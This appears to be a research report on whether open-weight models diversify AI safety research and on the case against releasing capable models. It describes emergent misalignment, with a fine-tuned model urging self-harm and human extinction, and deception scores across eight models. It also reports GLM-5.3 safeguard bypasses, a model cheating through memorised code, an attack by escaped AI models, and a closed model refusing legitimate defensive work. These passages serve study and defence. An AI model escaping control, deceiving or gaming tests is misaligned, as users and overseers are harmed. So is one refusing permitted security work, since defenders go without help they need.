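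Some groups have tried to set broader priorities. The agenda that François and colleagues reported from the 2024 meeting includes better content filters, a wider range of harms and more say for the people AI affects. Staff from Google DeepMind and Meta helped write it, so company researchers can see gaps in the usual agenda, even if their employers don't publish much about those gaps.

### What the evidence establishes

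The best-measured claim behind this question is that the leading companies' published safety research is narrow. Up to early 2025 it focused mostly on training and testing models, and the companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities did to bias, misinformation and medical uses. These publication counts may not describe the companies' research in late 2026, when AI agents are much more capable.

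The explanation that commercial pressure shapes the companies' safety research is mostly inferred from their incentives. It fits some of the evidence, such as the companies' interest in hallucinations, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of the companies' staff and leaders out of their analysis. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on models' internal workings, and its history may explain that better than commercial pressure does.

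The claim that narrow company research makes AI less safe is also an inference. Researchers with different concerns found a fault in one safety method, the language filters, but we can't tell from one example how many faults the companies miss. The worry is most convincing for harms that develop while people use a product, because companies publish little about these harms and outsiders usually can't see the records needed to study them.

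## Do open weights make safety research more varied?

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders a copy that they can inspect, retrain and keep, though not records of how people use the model. Researchers have used such copies for studies they couldn't have done through a chat window. But a lot of useful safety research needs only a model's answers, so open weights have probably expanded the methods outsiders can use more than the subjects they study.

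### What each level of access allows

The table sets out four levels of access. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What it adds | A study that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Sending prompts and reading the replies | Checking whether a model refuses harmful requests in different languages |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Training the model on new examples, within the developer's limits | Checking whether training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly elsewhere |
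| White-box access | Reading and changing the weights and internal calculations | Finding what inside a model produces a refusal |
| White-box access and training data | Seeing what the model learned from | Finding which training examples caused a fault |

Researchers often call question-and-answer access "black-box" access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also uses "outside-the-box" for access to training data, documentation and other information about how a developer built a model.

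Many safety tests only require sending a model prompts and reading its answers. *TukaBench* (2026), for example, measures whether people can trick models into giving harmful answers in African languages. The researchers sent the same kind of prompts over the internet to closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI and to open-weight models from five developers. François and colleagues listed a shortage of multilingual tests among the gaps in safety work, and researchers can fill that gap without published weights.

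Fine-tuning lets researchers see how a model changes with further training, which prompting can't. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the closed model GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it without access to GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can sometimes find something important without them.

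Fine-tuning also gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), because it can bring out harmful behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. But fine-tuning through a developer's service costs more and allows less than fine-tuning a downloaded model, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The developer chooses the training method, so a researcher can't easily test whether a different method would have caused the same problem.

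White-box access lets researchers look for causes inside the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines how closely a model's safety behaviour is linked to the language a person writes in. The team used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. It trained one for every layer of a Llama model and a Qwen model, 60 in all, and used a set that Google had already published for Gemma. Training these tools requires access to a model's internal activity, which a service that returns only answers does not provide.

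A closed model's safety filters can also block research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. But white-box research doesn't strictly require public release, because a developer could let outsiders run any calculation on a model without letting them copy it.

Weights alone don't reveal what a model learned from. To tell whether a model exaggerates a bias or merely repeats it, researchers have to compare the model with its training data. They also need the data to check whether the model had already seen their test questions. Domingues and colleagues, who worked with open-weight models, say they can't rule out that possibility. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison passes on Nathan Lambert's more worrying point that, without the training data,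 nobody can be certain a model won't insert security holes into the code it writes.

### Tracing a fault to its training examples

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault in Olmo 2, one of Ai2's fully open models, to the training examples that caused it. Near the end of training, Ai2 had trained the model to prefer the better answer in each of 378,341 pairs. Ai2 built the pairs automatically by collecting answers from 20 language models, grading them with GPT-4o, and pairing the best answer with one of the others.

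Before this stage, the model refused almost all harmful requests. The finished model also refused them, but when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", it complied about 7% of the time. Ordinary safety tests miss this fault because they use harmful requests without added instructions, but real users often specify a length or format.

To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri took harmful requests that the old version refused and the new version answered. They ran both responses through the old version, recorded its internal activity for each, and subtracted one record from the other to get a list of numbers describing the change in behaviour. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their numbers matched those for the change in behaviour.

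Some of the pairs Xiao and Aranguri found had reversed labels, because GPT-4o had graded an answer that complied with a harmful request above one that refused. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating the last stage of training reduced the fault by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. The ranking took 36 hours on one consumer graphics card and cost about $10.

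Anyone could have found this fault by asking the right questions, but comparing the model's internal activity required the weights, and finding the bad examples and retraining without them required the training data. Xiao and Aranguri chose Olmo because they knew of no other recent, competitive family that came with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Studies like theirs therefore depend heavily on one non-profit, Ai2. Its models are not far behind, at least for their size. In Ai2's tests for *Olmo 3* (2025), the version with 32 billion weights came within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and coding.

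*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a related method for tracing refusals to training examples. The researchers fitted a simple set of rules to a model's refusals, then measured how single training pairs changed the rules. A pair about violent content also changed the rules for unrelated requests, such as those about copyright. If real models behave like the fitted rules, a developer who fixes one kind of refusal may change others without noticing.

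### What eight models revealed that one would have hidden

Domingues and colleagues tested how easily emergent misalignment appears in eight open-weight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. They trained each model separately on each of 13 sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect financial advice, producing 104 altered models. For 12 of the sets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the bad answers seem to have caused the effect, rather than the extra training.

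They then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear. They left out items on the same subject as the extra training. The score is the increase in a model's rate of misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a model that misbehaved on 20% of the items before the extra training and 60% after it rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.5. The table gives each model's average score over all the training sets.

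| Model | Weights (billions) | Average score | Score for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | 14 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 70 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 8 | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 12 | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 4 | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 32 | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 31 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 27 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

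A researcher who had studied only Qwen3.8 would have concluded that the problem doesn't exist, while one who had studied only Ministral would have thought that almost any narrow training could ruin a model. The difference probably has more to do with how each developer designs and trains its models than with their size. The two Gemma 3 models scored almost the same, and so did the two Qwen3 models, although one is four times as large as the other. But Ministral scored more than twice as high as the Gemma model closest to it in size. Researchers could hardly have learned this from one company's models.

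Gemma 4 has a low average score but a high deception score. The models were already deceptive on 46% to 70% of the relevant items before the extra training, so they had less room to get worse, and a modest rise produces a large score. Still, reporting only the average would have made Gemma 4 look almost unaffected.

The ranking is less secure. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They used LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. In 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, the add-on changes only part of the calculation, which may explain why Qwen3.8 hardly changed. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from damage to its abilities rather than misalignment.

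*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 13 model families and points to a different cause of weak safety. When DeepSeek trained smaller existing models on R1's output, the new models consistently did worse on safety than the originals. This process, called distillation, seems to have passed on R1's skills while weakening the original safety training. The finding matters if other open developers rely on distillation, and researchers could not have made it without both versions of each model.

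### Running the same test again

A scientific result is more trustworthy if other people can repeat the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies with closed models make this difficult by regularly retiring them. A researcher who tested a model last year may now have access only to its successor, and any difference in the results could come from the new model or from a mistake in the original study. Downloaded weights stay the same, so researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model as long as someone keeps a copy.

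A developer can also withdraw a closed model just when it becomes interesting to study. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was right to protect its users, but outsiders lost the chance to study what had gone wrong. By contrast, anyone will still be able to examine OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b ten years from now.

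A study with fixed weights still isn't fully repeatable if it uses a closed model as a judge. Domingues and colleagues judged answers with a Llama model, which anyone can keep, and OpenAI's closed gpt-4.1-mini. Once OpenAI retires gpt-4.1-mini, nobody will be able to repeat that half of the judging exactly. Xiao and Aranguri used GPT-5-mini, which is also closed, to decide which responses were harmful. For others to check the judging later, researchers would have to publish the graded answers as well as the scores.

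Repeatable studies can also become irrelevant. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that users of open models switch to a new one whenever it outperforms the last, so individual models quickly become obsolete. A researcher can still rerun a 2023 experiment on Llama 2, but few people will care about the result unless it also holds for the models they use now.

### Do the results apply to frontier models?

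Critics can reasonably object that outsiders are studying the wrong models. The largest model in Domingues and colleagues' test has 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 40 times as many. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for models that reason step by step, used models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The best open-weight models may be close to the frontier, but the models academics study are much further behind.

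Findings about emergent misalignment have transferred only partly from GPT-4o to open models. Training on insecure code badly affected GPT-4o, but when Domingues and colleagues put the original study's eight questions to open models they had trained on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers rounded to zero. Other kinds of bad training data did affect these models strongly. The two newest models were the least affected, so results from older models may exaggerate the problem in newer ones.

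Results from models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave need even more care. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability tools find in such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. Xiao and Aranguri cite a related worry that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, making the bad behaviour easier to detect than it would be in a commercial product. The fault they studied in Olmo is useful partly because it came from Ai2's normal training.

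Experiments on a small open model can't measure how often a frontier model will misbehave, but they can show that a kind of failure is possible and provide a method for detecting it, which a company can then try on its own models. Researchers have used open models to trace emergent misalignment to patterns of internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken. They still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Domingues and colleagues attribute this partly to each explanation relying on different models and training methods, a problem that more comparisons across open models could help solve.

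Some open models are also close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues note that R1's release made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Results from open models don't always need to transfer to closed ones, because a fault in an open model matters to the people who use it even if Claude and GPT don't have it.

### The same few families

Research on open models may have a monoculture of its own if most outsiders study the same few families.

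The evidence suggests that research is concentrated on a few model families, although no published count seems to cover safety papers alone. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* counted how many of 277,735 AI papers mentioned each family in their titles or abstracts between December 2022 and August 2026. Llama led with 5,649 mentions. The share of papers mentioning it peaked at 2.66% in late 2024 and had fallen to 1.92% by the summer of 2026, when Qwen's share was 1.30%. This is weak evidence, because the analysis is unsigned, a mention doesn't show that researchers used the model, and many papers name their models only in the main text.

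Among users in general, Qwen is further ahead. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, it replaced Llama as the usual choice for many tasks during 2025, and adoption of newcomers such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot was still limited. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open-weight models, lists Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI as the leaders. Researchers may have been slower than other users to leave Llama because they want to compare their results with older studies.

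Recent safety papers show a similar pattern, though these four are too few to establish it. Domingues and colleagues used Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral. The study of safety and language used Llama, Qwen and Gemma. *ThinkSafe* used Qwen models and DeepSeek's small distilled models, which DeepSeek made by further training Qwen and Llama. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of how safely models talk to children, reports results for three Llama and three Qwen models. None of these lists includes the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

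Existing tools help explain why researchers focus on a few model families. Google has published sparse autoencoders for every layer of a Gemma 2 model, so anyone who studies that model can skip weeks of preparation. Each new tool makes its model family more attractive to the next researcher. A well-known model with good tools and plenty of earlier results for comparison is the safest choice for one team, but if many teams make that choice, the field can learn too little about models outside three heavily studied families.

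Studies of different open models can also share a judge. GPT-4o graded the answers in Olmo 2's training data, and OpenAI models helped judge the results for both Domingues and colleagues and Xiao and Aranguri. If OpenAI's models consistently fail to detect some kind of harm, researchers using different open models could all miss it. Domingues and colleagues chose judges from two companies partly to avoid this problem, and other researchers should probably do the same.

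These are real weaknesses, but a few families are still better than one. The models come from companies in several countries, which trained them in different ways, and their wide range of scores for emergent misalignment shows that the differences are substantive. Open weights also make the problem fairly easy to reduce, because a reviewer who suspects that a result is specific to Llama can download Qwen and run the same test on it.

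### What a large model costs a small laboratory

Most academics can't afford to keep a model like Kimi K3 running all year, but research doesn't usually need that. At Spheron's prices, a week on the cheapest suitable machine would cost about $9,000, which is a lot for a student but manageable for many funded projects. Fine-tuning K3 or recording its internal activity would take more memory and skill than running it, so that work would cost more.

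Academics can instead send prompts to a hosting company, as *TukaBench* did for its open-weight models. This is much cheaper, but most hosts return only the model's answers. With the largest open models, many academics therefore get little more than they would from a closed service, except that the developer can't retire the model.

Limited budgets also affect studies of smaller models. Domingues and colleagues say that repeating their 104 training runs with different random starting points and settings would have needed far more computing power. Xiao and Aranguri found several unexpected behaviours in Olmo but thoroughly tested only one, because each test required repeating a stage of training.

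Small models are the right choice for many questions, as the $10 ranking shows. The cost of computing power becomes a serious obstacle when a behaviour appears only in very capable models. Publishing those models' weights does little for academics unless someone also pays for the computing power.

### New methods, mostly familiar subjects

Open models clearly allow research that closed ones don't. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reaches the same conclusion from a sample of papers that used open models. Nearly 90% of the papers had authors at academic institutions, about half had authors at companies, and about 35% had both. Open-model research is therefore mostly academic, but much of it isn't independent of industry. However, the companies CSET counted include many besides the leading AI developers.

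Researchers also do a lot of work without weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on open and closed language models in healthcare, found 6,198 papers that named a particular language model in their title or abstract up to June 2024. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones and 933 both. The count covers all subjects, so it doesn't show which models safety researchers chose. CSET suggests that some researchers prefer closed models because they are more capable and easier to use.

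Weights are most useful for studying a model's internal workings, attacking it and training it to behave better. These three topics already made up 72% of the safety papers Silva counted, so publishing more weights may simply add more people to the busiest parts of the field. Research on less-studied subjects often needs other resources. For example, researchers need volunteers or records of real conversations to study whether people become dependent on chatbots.

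More people working on a familiar subject can still make the research more varied. An outsider can pick a model from any developer, look for faults the developer would rather not find, and publish without permission. Open weights therefore seem to make safety research more independent and its methods more varied, but to have much less effect on which harms it covers.

### An experiment on the value of variety

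Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied the value of variety among language models rather than researchers. AI models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. A model trained repeatedly on its own output loses information and accumulates errors, a problem called model collapse. Hodel and West tested whether a group of different models would resist this better than a single model.

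Hodel and West started with identical copies of a small language model and about 800,000 tokens of text. In one version of the experiment, a single copy trained on all the text. In the others, they divided the same text at random among 2, 4 or 16 copies. Every model then wrote new text, and the researchers mixed it, divided it equally among the models and trained them on it. They did this for ten rounds, and after each one they measured how well the models predicted a separate set of genuine text.

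They measured diversity with the Hill–Shannon index, which ecologists use to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat:

D = exp(−Σ wₘ ln wₘ)

Here wₘ is the share of model m. Four models with equal shares give a diversity of 4. If one model has 85% and the others have 5% each, the diversity is only about 1.8, slightly less than that of two models with equal shares. All the models in the experiment had equal shares, so the diversity was the number of models.

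A single model did best at first, since it had the most text to learn from, but its performance fell sharply in later rounds. A group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 began badly but improved. Hodel and West got the same result with two families of small models, OPT and GPT-2. With a larger version of OPT, which had 350 million weights instead of 125 million, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with genuine text in each round helped the single model most but barely changed the best number of models.

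Hodel and West hypothesize that a model learns little from text that closely resembles what it already knows, but that the same text may be useful to another model. They say the experimental result would stand even if this explanation proved wrong.

The experiment suggests that splitting a fixed safety research budget among several teams might slow progress at first, because each team has less to work with, and speed it up later, when the teams can correct each other's mistakes. But it is only suggestive, because safety research differs from the experiment in several ways. A model that trains on its own output gets no new information about the world, whereas researchers run experiments that can prove them wrong. The models differed only in which random share of the text they had seen, while research teams differ in their aims, methods and funding. The models also learned from an even mixture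 of everyone's output, but researchers choose whose papers to read. And predicting text is a very different task from finding a dangerous fault.

The models were also tiny. Hodel and West estimate that leading commercial models have trillions of weights, and say repeating the experiment at that scale would be infeasible. They took part of their idea from research on diversity among scientists, so their result isn't independent evidence that diversity helps scientists. If the comparison holds at all, it supports having several teams with enough resources to do good work rather than as many teams as possible, because 16 models did worse than four over ten rounds in the main experiment.

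## What is the case against releasing capable models?

Publishing weights lets researchers retrain a model, keep it and study it without anyone's permission, and it lets criminals do the same. The argument against releasing capable models has four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities can help people cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. A developer can't monitor how people use published weights or take them back.
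3. People can remove a published model's safeguards.
4. Above some level of capability, the expected harm is greater than the benefits of release.

If models above some level of capability would do more harm than good once published, developers shouldn't publish them, even if every open model so far has done more good than harm. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this argument early, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had been good for most software and AI so far, but that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

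Few people dispute the second and third premises. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts both, although three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models. The other five work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI developer. Ordinary users can't retrain a large model. But once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, anyone can download it. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge a release by the most dangerous version that a well-equipped group could make from it. They also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed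 one, because a developer that misjudges a closed model can still add filters and ban users.

Hardware costs give some protection, since the price of renting a machine that can run Kimi K3 would deter a bored teenager but not an organised criminal group.

### What Amodei accepts and what he disputes

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models after it didn't sign the industry letter of July 2026. In Anthropic's published reply, Dario Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

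His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army and security services.

Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may pose more of these risks than closed ones, whichever country they come from. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out attacks. Instead he wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety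 tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants testing to settle the matter.

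Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, points out that Amodei praises only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Amodei doesn't say what should happen in the hardest case, when an open model fails a safety test. If its developer couldn't publish it, the policy would effectively ban some of the most capable open models, though not open models in general.

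### Marginal risk as a procedure

Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and closed chatbots, so some of the harm they do with an open model would have happened without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
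2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

A researcher who shows that a chatbot will write a convincing scam email has identified a threat. But we know little about the marginal risk until someone checks whether criminals already write equally convincing emails and whether spam filters would catch the chatbot's.

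In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse of open models, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons. They found that most studies hadn't clearly measured the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to that of existing technology. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had looked at different steps in assessing the risk. For most kinds of misuse, they concluded that the evidence was too weak to judge the marginal risk, not that the risk was low.

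### GLM-5.3 as a test case

GLM-5.3 is the best model for trying out the procedure because several groups have tested its hacking skills. The threat is that criminals with some technical skill but no experts of their own will use it to find software flaws and build working attacks.

When Z.ai published the weights in August 2026, these criminals could already use GLM-5.2, whose cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). More capable closed models existed, but OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using the ones best at building attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

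Existing defences include software updates, network monitoring and the checks that developers of closed models run on their users. An attacker who switches to GLM-5.3 avoids those checks.

CAISI published evidence of added risk on 17 September in its assessment of GLM-5.3. It called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. The table combines Anthropic's results with Z.ai's self-reported scores and tests by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic's results come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and Z.ai's scores come from the journalists Baptista and Chen.

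| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's in-house test, complete attacks | 4% of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, average score | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
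| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Claude Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test | Irregular |

The two ExploitBench results seem to conflict, because GLM-5.3 nearly equals Anthropic's model in one and is far behind in the other. They differ partly because Anthropic used Mythos Preview for comparison, which it had announced about five months earlier, while Z.ai used the newer Mythos 5. The scoring also differs. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, while Z.ai's score averages the capabilities that the model achieved on each task, as its model card *GLM-5.3* explains. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have almost caught up with Mythos Preview but not with Mythos 5.

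Attacks have also become cheap. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher spent 20 minutes on the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash model, which then ran for eight hours and produced a working attack for $20.40 in usage fees. The flaws it used were already public, so defenders would have had a chance to fix them.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own account, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulations, attackers got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the approach, while the same approaches failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Within days of GLM-5.3's launch, several outside developers had published altered versions.

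Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, because customers who worry about open models may pay more for Claude. Its comparison also makes Claude's safeguards look good, although Amazon researchers had bypassed those of Claude Fable 5 in June. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", which is harsh because the model refused a direct malicious request and Z.ai had spent two weeks on extra safety work.

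Other evidence supports Anthropic's main finding. CAISI reached broadly the same view, though an American agency may not be neutral about a Chinese model either. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

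Irregular gave a reason for caution about the scores. In a separate test, it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of this code in training, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous, so it might do less well on private software it has never seen. Closed models also use remembered code, so this probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparisons between open and closed models.

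CAISI's four-month lag may also understate the marginal risk. The comparison included some American models that only vetted users could get, and when CAISI tested Kimi K3, it switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to find out who is ahead, but marginal risk depends on what a criminal could have used instead, and OpenAI would not switch off its safeguards for a criminal.

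GLM-5.3 therefore probably adds a real risk from attackers who have some skill but no expert staff, and much less risk from states, which already employ experts. Nobody knows how many extra attacks this will cause. These results all come from controlled tests, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

### How the baseline moves

Each release changes what attackers already have, and so changes the marginal risk of the next one. In June 2026 security researchers worried that GLM-5.2 would make hacking cheaper and easier, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported. Two months later GLM-5.2 was part of the baseline for judging the marginal risk of GLM-5.3. If another company now published a model with the same hacking skills as GLM-5.3, the new model's marginal risk would be close to zero.

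Comparing each new model only with the previous one can make a series of releases look safer than it is. Suppose each new open model raises the expected damage from cyberattacks by 5% over the previous one, and each developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases, the expected damage is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although nobody decided to accept an increase that large. Tse and colleagues warn about this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

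Every developer in this example could have reasoned soundly. If rivals would publish equally capable models anyway, a company prevents little harm by holding one back. Marginal risk is therefore a good measure for a company deciding whether to release one model, but a poor one for a government, which can influence many companies at once.

Companies that keep their models closed use the same reasoning when it suits them. In June, for example, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to what Kimi K2.7 could already do.

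### The Hugging Face attack

The fifth step is to assess how easily people can defend themselves. Open models can help, and the clearest example is the attack by escaped OpenAI models on Hugging Face in July 2026. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first asked Claude Fable 5 to help analyse the attack, but the model's guardrails failed to identify the work as defensive. The company then turned to the open model GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's version of the report.

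In this case the closed models did the damage and an open one helped to stop it, which is the reverse of what critics of open models usually fear. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was about four months behind the best models in hacking skills.

This is still only one case, and the account comes from a company that makes its money from open models. Jernite was also one of Kapoor's co-authors in 2024. We can't tell how long Hugging Face would have taken with another tool, or whether Anthropic could have switched off the guardrails for Hugging Face if there had been time to ask.

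Restricted access to a closed model has also helped defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a much larger result than containing one attack, but this figure also comes from the company that ran the programme. Glasswing shows how much chosen defenders can do with a head start, but a supplier's filter can also mistake a defender for an attacker, as happened to Hugging Face.

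### Who gains more in cyber

Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so the balance between them often depends on who uses it first. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If the program's makers run the model first and fix those 60, an attacker who later runs the same model will find few, if any, flaws to exploit. If the attacker runs it first, he can exploit all 60.

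The gap between closed and open models can therefore protect people if defenders use the stronger closed models while it lasts. But the gap is shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

A fix also protects only the people who install it. A large bank may update its systems within days, while a small hospital may rely on an old machine whose maker has gone out of business. Open models could therefore make well-run organisations safer and badly run ones less safe.

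An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends spending less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Better security is worth having whether or not that claim is true. But the claim is more convincing for models people can already download than for future ones, because only a few companies can train models near the frontier and each can still decide not to release its weights.

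### Why biology may be different

Amodei worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology. He fears that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. Defenders would need years to respond, even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines.

The difference comes from what each side has to do after it gets an answer from the model. A software company can write a fix once and copy it to millions of computers almost free. A vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured, and given to people one at a time. Defenders in biology also can't repair the underlying flaw in the human immune system.

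A hacker can test an attack on a computer within seconds, however, while a biological attacker has to do slow physical work that requires skill and materials. Societies can make those materials harder to get. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring DNA manufacturers to check customers' orders. Such checks work whichever model the customer used, even if someone has removed its safeguards.

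### Evidence from the laboratory

Whether AI can replace a biologist's practical skill is therefore central to this part of the argument. In the best experiment on this question, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over several weeks, the novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled the main steps of making a virus.

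Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, which includes both no effect and a doubling.

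The trial is a good template for step four because it compared AI with a tool that everybody already has. It tested novices, though, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help. The AI models it used are also out of date. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, several months after the trial. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the result holds for current open models.

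*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, then compared the result with other open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. It may have been more capable in biology than other open models, but only slightly. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

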